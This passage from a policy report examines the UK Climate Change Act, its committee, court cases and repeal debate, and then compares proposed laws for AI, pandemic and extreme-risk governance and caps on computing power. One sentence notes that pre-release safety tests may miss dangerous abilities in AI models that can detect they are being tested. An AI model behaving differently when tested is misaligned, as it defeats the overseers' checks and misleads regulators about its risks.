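The Committee's influence is easier to trace through its advice. Harriet Dudley's doctoral thesis examines some 700 of its recommendations alongside the government's replies. These records show which advice ministers were willing to accept in public, but a minister can accept a recommendation and then do little, or adopt a policy that was already planned. Electricity prices show the limits of the Committee's influence. Making electricity cheaper has been its top recommendation for several years, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026). The government has now moved some policy costs off household bills, but the Committee thinks this is too little to persuade many people to replace a gas boiler.

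The Committee has had the most success with its advice on budget levels. Governments of both parties have generally followed it. In 2021, for example, a Conservative government set a 78% cut for the sixth budget. Ministers find it much easier to agree to a total for emissions many years away than to a change in next year's electricity bills.

### Coal, steel and the limits of the credit

British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, but the Act did not cause all of the fall. Emissions had already dropped by roughly a fifth before Parliament passed it, largely because power companies switched from coal to gas in the 1990s. The recession that began in 2008 also made the first carbon budget easier to meet.

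Almost half of the reduction in UK emissions since 2008 has come from electricity. Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's power in 2012, and the last coal-fired station closed in September 2024. Several policies contributed to this shift. European pollution rules forced old plants to close or fit expensive equipment, and the EU's trading scheme put a price on carbon. Britain added its own carbon tax on power generation in 2013 and subsidised wind and solar farms.

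The Act did not specifically require any of these measures. It gave the government a reason to adopt the British ones, but the EU had separately obliged Britain to expand renewable energy by 2020, and the Treasury also wanted revenue from the carbon tax. It seems reasonable to think the Act helped speed up the end of coal and kept later governments from reversing it, but nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much it contributed.

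Industrial decline is a more awkward part of the record. Emissions from industry are 56% lower than in 2008. In 2025 they fell by 5.4 million tonnes, while the country's total fell by about 7.5 million. Most of the industrial drop followed the closure of the blast furnaces at the Port Talbot steelworks in Wales, which will use electric furnaces instead. The rest came from lower output in energy-intensive industries, part of a trend the Committee traces to the 1990s.

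Closing a factory helps Britain meet its carbon budget even if it then imports the same goods from a country that emits more to make them, because the budget covers only emissions produced at home, plus Britain's share of international flights and shipping. High energy costs have contributed to some closures, so critics who say Britain is exporting its emissions are partly right. But manufacturing was shrinking long before the Act, and the decline of coal power, which accounts for much more of the fall in emissions, was a real reduction.

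The next carbon budgets depend most on the sectors where the Act has had the least effect. Electricity supply now produces only 7% of British emissions. Transport and buildings are the largest sources, and cutting their emissions means changing what millions of people drive and how they heat their homes. Fewer than 2% of British homes have a heat pump.

### Judges and the sixth budget

In October 2021 the government published its strategy for meeting the sixth carbon budget. Friends of the Earth and other groups challenged the strategy, and the High Court ruled it unlawful in July 2022. The policies whose effects officials could quantify fell about 5% short of the required cuts. Neither the minister who approved the strategy nor Parliament had received enough detail on what each policy would contribute.

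The government published a second plan in March 2023. In May 2024 the High Court ruled that plan unlawful too, because the minister had wrongly assumed that every policy in it would deliver in full. The government published a third version in October 2025, more than four years after Parliament approved the budget. Fankhauser and colleagues recommended in 2018 that the Act should set a deadline for these plans, and the delay suggests they were right.

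The rulings show that the Act, unlike a voluntary target, allows a court to make ministers rewrite a national plan. A campaign group persuaded a judge to do this because the plan's numbers did not add up. But the Committee found that the new plan projected slower emissions cuts from road transport and buildings than the rejected one, partly because the government had reduced its support for poorer households to insulate and heat their homes.

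Britain has pledged under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68% by 2030, but the Act does not make that pledge binding. In its October 2025 plan, the government admits that it will miss the target. The same plan does meet the sixth carbon budget, which is binding, although the Committee thinks that many of the measures it relies on are risky or poorly worked out. From 2031 to 2037, for instance, 17% of the reductions would come from machines and other engineered methods that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the plan does not explain in detail how the country would build them. The legal duty appears to make ministers produce a plan whose projected cuts meet the budget, but it cannot make the plan likely to succeed.

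The Committee's June 2026 report found that credible plans covered 44% of the emissions cuts needed for 2030. Plans with some risks covered another 15%, plans with significant risks 19%, and insufficient plans 4%. No policy covered the remaining 17%. To meet the pledge, emissions would have to fall almost twice as fast as before. The outlook had improved by about 11 million tonnes since the previous year's assessment, but it was still 64 million tonnes short.

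The Good Law Project, a campaign group that took part in the earlier cases, is raising money for a new legal challenge to what it regards as the government's failure to act, according to its *Make the government step up on climate*.

### The case for repeal

In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act if the party won the next election. She accepted that climate change was real but did not propose a replacement. Reform UK, which was leading in the polls, had already promised to "ditch net-zero". Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister who had put net zero into law, called Badenoch's promise a "retrograde step".

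Badenoch argued that the Act had loaded the country with costs and that Britain could not reach net zero without bankrupting itself. The Committee estimates the net cost at about 0.2% of national income. That figure subtracts later fuel savings from earlier spending on equipment, and it could prove too low if technology prices stop falling. Even so, the cost would have to be many times higher to justify talk of bankruptcy. Jim Watson of University College London told Carbon Brief that the main cause of high bills had been expensive gas rather than climate policy. Climate policies do raise the price of electricity somewhat, which is why the Committee wants the government to take the remaining policy costs off electricity bills.

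Supporters of the Act also point to the cost of doing nothing. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent fiscal forecaster, estimated in 2025 that 3°C of global warming could shrink the British economy by 8% by the early 2070s. This is a good argument for global action but a weaker one for a British law, because Britain cannot prevent that warming alone.

That is the basis of Badenoch's second argument, that there is little point in a country with 1% of the world's emissions acting alone. Carbon Brief replies that Britain is not alone, since 69 countries now have framework climate laws, up from four in 2008, and countries with net zero targets produce about three-quarters of the world's emissions. Countries that each emit 1% or less together produce around a third of the total, so a large share of emissions would go uncut if they all refused to act for this reason.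 However, many of the other countries' targets are weaker than Britain's and are not backed by law. The strength of Carbon Brief's reply therefore depends on how far other governments keep their promises.

Conservatives also object that the Act makes governments interfere in people's lives. Claire Coutinho, the party's energy spokeswoman, compared it to the central planning of the 1970s. The Act does not require ministers to restrict meat or flights, or to ban anything, and they can reject the Committee's advice on such measures. But a cap of 107 million tonnes a year narrows their choices, because they could hardly meet it if most people still drove petrol cars and heated their homes with gas.

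There is also a democratic argument for repeal, since the voters of 2040 may have other priorities and it is not obvious why a Parliament elected in 2024 should decide how much they emit. But emissions also bind future people, who can repeal an Act of Parliament much more easily than they can reverse the warming caused by carbon dioxide.

Repeal would need a new bill and the approval of both Houses, although the Lords could only delay it. Estelle Dehon, a barrister who specialises in climate cases, told Carbon Brief that repeal without similar new commitments would breach Britain's obligations under the climate treaties and human rights law. The trade agreement with the EU also contains rules against weakening climate protection. These obligations would make repeal more damaging to Britain's diplomatic relations, and perhaps to its trade, but British courts would still have to apply the new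 law.

A government that wanted to avoid such a fight could keep the Act and stop paying for the policies. Fankhauser and colleagues warned in 2018 that the Act might not give enough protection against backsliding.

### Where the Act stands in late 2026

The seventh budget became law just after Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister. Andy Burnham, who had voted for the budget as a newly elected MP, succeeded him in July. In September Burnham said he was "determined" to reach net zero by 2050, according to The News International's *Andy Burnham sends strong message on UK’s net zero target* (2026).

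The same month, MPs on the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee declared the old political consensus over. Their *Zero sum game* (2026) attributes this to the shock in gas prices and the rising cost of living, which the committee believes led people to blame clean energy for a problem that fossil fuels had caused. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so Conservatives may not accept the explanation, but the votes in June leave little doubt that the consensus has ended.

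War in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices again, and John Healey, the chancellor, used the October budget to say that the government's priority was now "first and foremost cheaper energy". He also said it remained "unshakably committed to net-zero". Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) found that the government had not explicitly weakened any climate target. But to help pay for defence, Healey took £1 billion from a programme to insulate homes and install heat pumps, which may lose up to £4.7 billion more. Hydrogen and carbon capture projects lost £700 million. The government had also approved a new gas field, Jackdaw, in the North Sea.

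BusinessGreen's *'Climate climbdown'* (2026) reports that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and others had warned before the budget that decisions like these could together breach the legal limits. It is too early to know whether they will. New oil and gas fields have a limited effect on a carbon budget, because most of the emissions come from burning the fuel, and the carbon budget counts those only when people burn it in Britain. Cutting support for heat pumps affects the carbon budget more directly. In June the Committee had already criticised the government for spending too little on heating and insulation for low-income homes.

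So far the Act has protected the targets much better than the funding for meeting them. The Committee's next progress report is due by the end of June 2027, and ministers must respond by October. The next general election must take place by August 2029 and could give the Conservatives and Reform UK the majority they need to repeal the Act.

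## Proposals for similar laws and committees on other risks

Since 2020, several groups in Britain have proposed new laws or expert bodies to make governments take AI, pandemics or extreme risks in general more seriously. The Ada Lovelace Institute names the Climate Change Act as a model in its work on AI. The other proposals mostly resemble the Act without copying it, and draw on ideas from banks, Welsh law and the failures of the Covid-19 response.

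### AI

*New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) is the main report on the subject from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI. It compares how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions. Smakman and Davies chose these three because journalists and politicians had already suggested them as models for AI, and because they differ a good deal from one another. Specialists wrote a case study of each, with Diski and Collington covering carbon. All three teams answered the same questions about aims, methods, public benefit, the cost of compliance and the effect on research and markets. Altogether they held 28 interviews and three roundtables.

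| Regime | What Smakman and Davies would borrow for AI | Weaknesses they found |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | A regulator has to approve each drug before sale, using evidence from trials | About 90% of harmful reactions go unreported |
| Finance | Stress tests for the whole system, an ombudsman for complaints, and personal penalties for senior managers | Competition with other financial centres led Britain to weaken its rules |
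| Carbon emissions | Fixed long-term goals with flexible policies, independent monitoring, and a duty that campaigners can enforce in court | The government faces no penalty for missing a target, and political support has fallen |

Parliament acted early on carbon, passing the Climate Change Act to prevent most of the damage from climate change. Medicines and banks came under strict rules only after disasters such as thalidomide and the 2008 financial crash. Smakman and Davies concluded that governments should not wait for complete evidence before regulating AI, partly because regulators often need legal powers to collect that evidence. They also noted that the Act passed during a rare period of agreement between the parties, and thought there might be similar agreement on AI in 2024.

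Two of their lessons are hard to apply together. They suggested legally requiring the government to act on harm from AI, so that people could sue if ministers did too little. They also argued that independent bodies should set the measures of success, because companies should not "mark their own homework". But they did not say what the measure for AI would be, and judges in the climate cases relied on one. The Act also binds only the government, so an AI version would need separate rules for companies.

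Smakman and Davies's interviews are good evidence of how the three regimes work, but much weaker evidence that any of these methods would work for AI. They acknowledge that AI is not equivalent to medicines, banking or carbon.

The closest proposal to a statutory AI committee came the same autumn. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written after discussions with companies, academics and campaigners, recommended making the government's AI Safety Institute independent by law. The AI Safety Institute would have advised ministers, regulators and the public, but would not have become a regulator itself, because companies might then have stopped cooperating with it.

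The paper's stated model for the institute was the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data and cannot punish anyone. The paper also compared the institute to technical bodies that develop measurements and standards. The institute sounds similar to the Climate Change Committee, whose main job is to tell Parliament whether the government is keeping its promises, but it would mainly have worked on improving safety tests.

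The paper cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. An earlier government had meant to make the centre independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute thought this had made it less effective. The same may be happening to the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By the end of that year, they had not introduced the bill that was supposed to make it independent.

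Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. His bill passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. He reintroduced it in 2025 without the government's support.

### Extreme risks in general

In *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, Toby Ord (2021) proposed that the British government manage all extreme risks through a single structure taken from the private sector. In a bank, the staff who make loans are the first line of defence and have to manage the risks they take. A separate risk department checks on them, and auditors check on both.

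| Line | Who | Job | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Eight units of two to six civil servants inside departments | Manage particular risks, such as AI, biological threats, extreme climate change and failure of the electricity grid | About £2.1 million |
| Second | A Chief Risk Officer with a small office | Give each risk to a named minister and check that departments are dealing with it | About £1 million |
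| Third | An independent institute with 13 staff | Audit the government's preparations and recommend improvements | About £1 million |

Another £4.14 million would have paid for the first projects, bringing the total to £8.26 million a year. In the version Ord sent to Parliament, a Deputy National Security Adviser replaced the Chief Risk Officer, and philanthropists were potentially willing to contribute about £5 million.

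Ord's best evidence was the government's record. Its 2017 public risk register estimated that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. Officials had planned for pandemic influenza, but not for a lockdown. They added volcanic ash to the national risk assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland had grounded flights, although there were records of a much larger eruption in the 1700s.

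The plan would have made clear who was responsible for each risk, which the Climate Change Act does not do. But its independent institute would have sent recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, who would have worked within government, whereas the Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament. That would have made it easier for ministers to ignore an embarrassing audit.

A House of Lords committee reached similar conclusions in December 2021, after hearing from 85 witnesses. Its members included the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords, 2021) criticised the government for neglecting unlikely disasters and slow-moving ones, and for keeping its plans from the councils, businesses and volunteers who would have to carry them out. It called for a yearly independent audit.

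In *UK National Resilience*, Buller (2023) quotes the peers' main proposal, an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the ministries, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The peers cited the Climate Change Committee as an authority on floods and heatwaves. Like that committee, their office would have been separate from the departments it assessed.

In CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord and two colleagues welcomed the peers' report but insisted on keeping the second and third lines of defence separate, because a Chief Risk Officer who both ran the system and audited it would be judging their own work.

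The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the peers' report, and in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) a Cabinet Office minister praised its "sure touch and elegant thinking". The government appointed a Head of Resilience and began making a yearly statement to Parliament on risk. Both were improvements, but ministers write the statement themselves, and nobody set up an independent office or institute.

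The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill had a broader aim. Lord Bird, who proposed it, wanted public bodies throughout the UK to consider people not yet born, and a commissioner to hold them accountable. He worked with the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which Cambridge students had helped to start and which also pressed for the Lords inquiry into risk. The government never supported the bill, and it did not become law.

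It was modelled on a Welsh law of 2015 rather than on the Climate Change Act. The Welsh law sets seven goals for Wales, such as being "healthier" and "more resilient", with dozens of indicators to track them. A commissioner can make recommendations to public bodies, which have to publish a response. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the law to challenge a school's closure, because she considered its central duty deliberately vague and aspirational.

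In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required federal agencies to assess the chance of disasters such as nuclear war, severe pandemics and asteroid impacts over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation, published the assessment in 2024. The law requires reports and plans but creates no independent committee to judge whether the government carries out the plans. In New Zealand, the researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have called for a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, modelled on the commissioner who has reported to parliament on the environment since the 1980s. The government has not adopted the idea.

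### What happened to the Covid-19 Inquiry's main recommendation

The strongest official support for a new body came from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett. Its first report, in July 2024, made ten recommendations. The last was to create such a body, and Hallett introduced it in the inquiry's *Module 1 Report* statement with the words "Lastly and most importantly".

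Hallett wanted an independent statutory body to assess how well the UK was prepared for emergencies that affect the whole country. It would have advised the UK's four governments, recommended what they needed to buy or build, and consulted charities and public health directors about vulnerable people. Because legislation takes time, she asked ministers to set up a temporary version within a year.

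The recommendation and another of Hallett's ten together come closer to the Climate Change Act than anything else proposed for pandemics, though the recommendation does not mention the Act. In the other, Hallett asked each government to report to its legislature at least every three years on the advice it had received, whether it had accepted that advice and what it had done since. Together, the two would have created an independent adviser and something like a duty to respond.

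In January 2025 the UK Government accepted that independent assessment was "essential" but did not commit to a new body, as Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. Six months later it refused to create one. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), ministers agreed that officials needed outside scrutiny to avoid groupthink, but did not think this required a statutory body.

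Ministers offered panels of experts instead. The UK Resilience Academy, which trains people for emergencies, would bring together a panel for each major risk in turn, with a chair from outside government. The experts would read the plans, interview officials and make recommendations. Ministers promised to publish the recommendations and what they had done in response, unless the material was classified. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) records a trial review in December 2025, and the regular panels were due to begin in April 2026.

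A panel of specialists in one risk may examine a plan more closely than a general committee would. But the panel stops examining the plan once it has finished its report, so nobody outside the government might check it again for years. The Cabinet Office did not set a deadline for ministers' replies, and a future government could end the arrangement without asking Parliament, whereas abolishing the Climate Change Committee would require an Act of Parliament.

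Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK now rates the government's progress on each recommendation in its *Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, because the group believes ministers face too little pressure to carry out what inquiries propose. The government publishes its own dashboard, last updated in November 2026. The families are independent of ministers but, unlike Hallett's proposed body, have no official standing to interview civil servants or inspect plans.

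Australia, by contrast, passed a law after its own Covid inquiry making its new Centre for Disease Control an independent agency, which opened on 1 January 2026. The centre does operational work, such as tracking diseases, as well as acting as a watchdog.

### An illustrative pandemic preparedness law

The law below is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. It follows the Climate Change Act as closely as the subject allows and adds a few provisions based on the Covid-19 Inquiry and the Act's failures.

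| Clause | Illustrative wording | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term goal | Ministers must ensure that by 2045 the country can detect a dangerous new outbreak within 7 days and offer people a vaccine within 100 days. | Section 1, with days in place of tonnes |
| 2. Five-year targets | Ministers must set interim targets at least five years ahead, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. | Sections 4 and 8, with a shorter lead time because medical technology changes quickly |
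| 3. Committee | A Pandemic Preparedness Committee will have its own staff and budget, and members with experience of public health, hospitals, social care, supply chains and economics. | The Climate Change Committee |
| 4. Advice | The Committee must recommend each target. Ministers who choose a different one must give reasons. | Sections 9, 10 and 34 |
| 5. Plan | Within 12 months of setting a target, ministers must publish their policies for meeting it, the cost and the minister responsible. | Sections 13 and 14, with the deadline they lack; Ord's named ministers |
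| 6. Exercises | The Committee must test the plan in a national exercise every three years and publish the results within six months. | The Inquiry, which wanted exercises every three years |
| 7. Progress report | The Committee must report to Parliament by 30 June each year. | Section 36 |
| 8. Duty to respond | By 15 October, ministers must accept or reject each recommendation and explain why. | Section 37 and the Inquiry |
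| 9. Information | The Committee may require documents from any public body. It must give secret findings to a committee of MPs and peers with security clearance. | New |
| 10. Missed targets | Ministers who miss a target must tell Parliament why and how they will make up for it. | Sections 18 and 19 |

Clauses 3 to 9 would be fairly easy to carry out. A government could appoint the experts and run the exercises within a couple of years. Clauses 1, 2 and 10 would be harder, because they only work if somebody can measure preparedness and tell whether ministers have met a target.

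### Looking for something like a tonne

Carbon dioxide emissions are unusually easy to write into a law. Because every tonne counts the same, officials can add up all the sources and publish a total every year. Ministers can influence the total, and scientists can explain why a lower one is better. The metrics that a pandemic law could use have only some of these advantages.

| Measure | Can outsiders check it every year? | Does a better figure mean less harm? | How ministers could cheat |
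|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes, unless the emissions have moved abroad | Let factories close and import the goods |
| Days to detect an outbreak | Only if there are enough outbreaks | Usually, but the benefit depends on the disease | Look less hard, so that some outbreaks never enter the record |
| Days to a vaccine | No, except by simulation | Yes, if the vaccine works and people can get it | Base the simulation on an easy virus |
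| Stocks of masks, tests and hospital beds | Yes | Only if the next disease requires them | Buy whatever is cheapest to count |

Days to detection is the most promising of these, because public health agencies already use it. A target called 7-1-7 gives countries seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven more to begin an effective response. Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied it to 41 outbreaks and similar events in five countries. Health workers detected 54% of them within a week, but only 27% met all three parts of the target.

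A health ministry can use those figures to find its weak points, but they would be a poor basis for a court case, because one country may have only a few serious outbreaks in five years. If it had five and detected four in time, its true rate of timely detection could statistically be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, so nobody could say with confidence whether it had become better prepared or merely been lucky.

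Days of delay in detecting an outbreak are also a less consistent measure than tonnes of emissions, because the effect of each day depends on how fast the disease spreads. Finding an outbreak a week late means about five times as many cases if they double every three days (2^(7/3)), but twice as many if they double every seven. And many outbreaks begin abroad, where British ministers have little control over how soon anyone notices them.

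The time to a vaccine matters even more, and governments already have a target for it. In 2021 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, backed the 100 Days Mission to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of an international emergency being declared. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine 307 days after WHO's declaration and 326 days after the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. A law would have to specify which date to count from, and ministers would have an interest in choosing the later one because it would make the target easier to meet.

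Careful drafting could settle that. A worse problem is that the country learns its true figure only during a pandemic, when it is too late to correct it. Exercises can produce an estimate, but the result depends on which virus the organisers imagine. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years before Covid-19, but they have worked on HIV since the 1980s without producing an effective vaccine. Whether a minister meets the target could therefore depend on the virus or on a company in another country.

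Targets for stocks and hospital capacity avoid these problems, since an auditor can count the masks in a warehouse. Parliament could make such a target binding, and a court could tell whether ministers had met it. But Britain had prepared for influenza before 2020 and could have met many targets of this kind. Even its high ranking in the Global Health Security Index, which covered much more than supplies, was a poor guide to how it would cope with the pandemic. A binding target would make the government buy masks, but it might also draw money away from whatever the next disease requires.

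AI has the same difficulties and some extra ones. Parliament could use the number of serious incidents as a measure, but that number would rise if companies reported more honestly, and a long run of small incidents is weak evidence of the chance of a catastrophe. The law could also require independent experts to test a growing share of powerful models before release. That share is easy to count, but the tests may miss dangerous abilities, especially in models that can detect that they are being tested. Computing power is easier to measure, and the next section considers whether governments could limit it. Whichever measure Parliament chose, British ministers would have limited influence over the result, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

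### What a law can do without an agreed measure

A committee can give independent advice even if its subject can't be reduced to a single number. A pandemic committee could report to Parliament every year, for example, that hospitals lacked isolation rooms or that nobody had planned for school closures. The law could still require ministers to publish the advice and respond by a fixed date. These duties would cost little, and a minister who claims to take pandemics seriously would find it awkward to oppose them.

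Similar laws and committees for other risks would have less force than those in climate policy. The Climate Change Committee can report the shortfall in the government's plans in millions of tonnes of emissions, and ministers have to explain the gap. A pandemic committee would more often have to rely on its own judgement that preparations were inadequate, and a minister could find an expert who disagreed.

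A binding budget like the one for carbon would not work for pandemic preparedness. A carbon budget works because the government can make up for slow progress on cars with faster progress on electricity, and everyone can see whether total emissions are under the cap. Preparedness has no comparable total, because a large stock of masks does not make up for a laboratory that misses the first cases.

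A court would also struggle to find that a plan was inadequate. In the 2022 climate case, the High Court could point to a numerical shortfall. Judges could order ministers to publish a missing pandemic plan or answer an overdue report, but they would have no similar figure to show that a plan was too weak. The Welsh school case suggests how they might treat a general duty to be prepared. The duty to act on AI that Smakman and Davies suggested would face the same problem.

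Britain has already tried binding targets in an area where people disagree about the measure. The Child Poverty Act 2010 required the government to reduce child poverty to set levels by 2020, measured mainly by household income. Ministers in the next governments argued that income was a misleading measure, partly because a recession can reduce relative poverty just by lowering middle incomes. In 2016 Parliament abolished the targets, but after pressure from the Lords it kept a duty to publish the income figures. Ministers had other reasons to drop the targets, since they were cutting benefits at the time, but the disagreement over the measure gave them a respectable argument.

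A sensible pandemic law would therefore keep clauses 3 to 9 but replace the binding goal with published indicators, which the committee could revise as knowledge improved. It could also include a few binding requirements for measures needed in almost any pandemic, such as a minimum testing capacity. The law would be weaker than the Climate Change Act, but it would bind ministers more than the expert panels they chose, because they could not quietly stop asking for advice.

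### Can a committee judge risks that are secret?

The Climate Change Committee works mostly from public statistics, but a committee on pandemics or AI might not be able to. Intelligence agencies keep secret what they know about biological weapons, the government classifies its full National Security Risk Assessment, and AI companies protect information about their unreleased models. A committee that sees only public information could reassure Parliament about a danger that insiders know to be serious, and people might trust that reassurance because the committee is independent.

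One answer is to let the advisers read classified material. The House of Lords committee on extreme risks read a version of the risk assessment marked "Official-Sensitive". Its members used it to check their conclusions, kept the contents confidential, and suggested changes to ministers in private. This shows that outsiders can handle some restricted material responsibly, but the marking belongs to the lowest of Britain's three levels of classification, and the peers needed the government's permission.

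Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees much more sensitive material and has a legal basis. It publishes reports with the secret passages removed, but the prime minister has to clear them first. Its report on Russian interference went to Boris Johnson in October 2019 but did not appear until July 2020, well after a general election. A pandemic committee with similar access would need a deadline for clearance, or ministers could use security as an excuse for delay.

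Governments also keep secrets that protect only themselves. In 2016 Britain simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and officials concluded that the country could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe one. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it. Care homes might have learned a great deal from the finding that they were unprepared, and it would have been of little use to a terrorist. The peers thought that fear of criticism often caused such secrecy. An independent committee with a duty to publish would make it harder to maintain.

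Secrecy is a manageable problem for pandemics. Hospitals need staff, tests and protective equipment whether a virus comes from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack. A committee could judge most of the country's preparations without knowing which foreign governments have biological weapons programmes, and a few members with security clearance could examine the rest.

Commercial secrecy about AI is harder to work around, because the information companies keep secret can include the danger itself. The AI Security Institute has tested companies' models largely by agreement with the companies. The Tony Blair Institute wanted to preserve that cooperation by keeping the AI Security Institute separate from any regulator. Cooperation may well give technical staff better access than a legal demand, since engineers can explain what worries them. But a company can stop cooperating, and is most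 likely to do so when it has something to hide.

The Bank of England's stress tests offer a better precedent. The Bank can require banks to hand over confidential information for the tests, and it publishes the results without revealing the details of their business. Companies may still conceal information despite such legal powers. Smakman and Davies mention allegations that drug companies withheld from regulators worrying safety data about the arthritis drug rofecoxib and the antidepressant paroxetine. Penalties for concealment and protection for employees who report it would help.

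Strong powers can also make a watchdog unpopular with the politicians it depends on. In 2001, Israel appointed a Commissioner for Future Generations who could demand information from public bodies and comment on new laws. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and it later abolished the post. Some members felt he had too much power to interfere in their work.

An AI committee would need more power to obtain information than the Climate Change Committee has, because a committee that relied on published research would add little to the work of the international scientific panels. Parliament could give that power to a regulator instead, which would collect AI companies' test results and pass them to the committee in confidence. The committee could then tell Parliament whether the government was responding adequately, even when it could not reveal all the evidence it had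 seen.

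## Carbon budgets and limits on computing power or on risk

Parliament can raise or lower Britain's five-year carbon budgets, but it can't change the remaining carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit with a stated probability of keeping warming below a given limit. Scientists calculate this from how the climate responds to emissions. Several writers have suggested a similar limit for AI, a cap on the computing power developers use. In principle, governments could also set a budget for risk itself.

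### Where the carbon budget comes from

The planet warms almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. This is partly because two effects offset each other. As carbon dioxide builds up in the air, each new tonne traps less extra heat, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it, so more stays in the air. A tonne emitted by a power station in 1990 therefore causes about as much warming as one emitted in 2030.

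Scientists can therefore start from a temperature limit and work out how much carbon dioxide is left:

Remaining budget = (warming limit − warming so far − further warming from other gases − delayed warming) ÷ warming per tonne − emissions from feedbacks

These are the latest figures for a limit of 1.5°C:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Warming limit | 1.5°C |
| Human-caused warming so far (average for 2016–2025) | 1.24°C |
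| Further warming expected from other gases and particles | 0.10°C |
| Delayed warming after carbon dioxide emissions stop | about 0°C |
| Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | 0.45°C |
| Emissions from the middle of the decade to the end of 2025 | 213 billion tonnes |
| Feedbacks, such as thawing permafrost | 7 billion tonnes |

The first four rows leave room for another 0.16°C of warming. Dividing that by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 gives about 356 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. Subtracting human emissions since then and the effect of feedbacks leaves about 136 billion tonnes. The published budget is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and the difference is due to rounding. At the 2025 rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the published budget would last a little over three years.

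The result is sensitive to its inputs because 0.16°C is a small difference between larger numbers. If warming so far were 0.01°C higher, the budget would shrink by 22 billion tonnes, or six months of emissions. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published in November, gives a remaining budget of 150 billion tonnes, although the world was on course to emit 43.3 billion tonnes during the year. A disagreement of less than 0.03°C about the inputs would be enough to explain the discrepancy. Depending on how far the world cuts methane and other gases, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the whole amount left.

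Carbon budgets also change when scientists revise their estimates. The IPCC put the budget at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. Over the next six years the estimate fell by 370 billion tonnes, although people emitted only about 250 billion. Most of the difference came from better modelling of air pollution, which contains particles that cool the planet. As countries clean up their air, the planet loses more of that cooling than scientists had expected.

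Budgets for higher limits are larger and less fragile. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C, again for an even chance of staying within the limit. Because warming is proportional to cumulative emissions, carbon dioxide will keep warming the planet until net emissions reach about zero, whichever limit governments choose.

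### Does compute behave like carbon?

Carbon dioxide has three properties that make it suitable for a budget. Emissions from different sources add up to a meaningful total. Officials can measure emissions, mostly by calculating them from records of fuel burned. A tonne also does roughly the same harm regardless of who emits it or when. Compute and the probability of catastrophe each have only some of these properties.

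| Property | Carbon dioxide | Compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it add up? | Yes | The operations do, but the danger does not | Nearly, if the risks are small |
| Can anyone measure it? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Does each unit do the same harm? | Nearly | No | Yes, by definition |

The main advantage of computing power as a basis for a budget is that it can be measured. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, points out that cloud providers already record each chip's use by the hour. The chip supply chain is also concentrated in very few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment.

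But total compute is much less informative than total emissions. Training a hundred models with 10^24 operations each takes as much compute as training one with 10^26, yet the single large model is likely to be far more capable than any of the others. Companies also need compute to run models after training them. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that OpenAI uses about 10^27 operations a year to answer its users, roughly what it takes to train one of the largest models. A cap on all compute would count compute used to help with homework the same as compute used to train a dangerous new system, while a cap on training alone would let companies run as many copies of a finished model as they liked.

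The harm per operation varies even more. A company can use the same chips to predict the shapes of proteins or to train a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems, and two equally large models may have very different safeguards.

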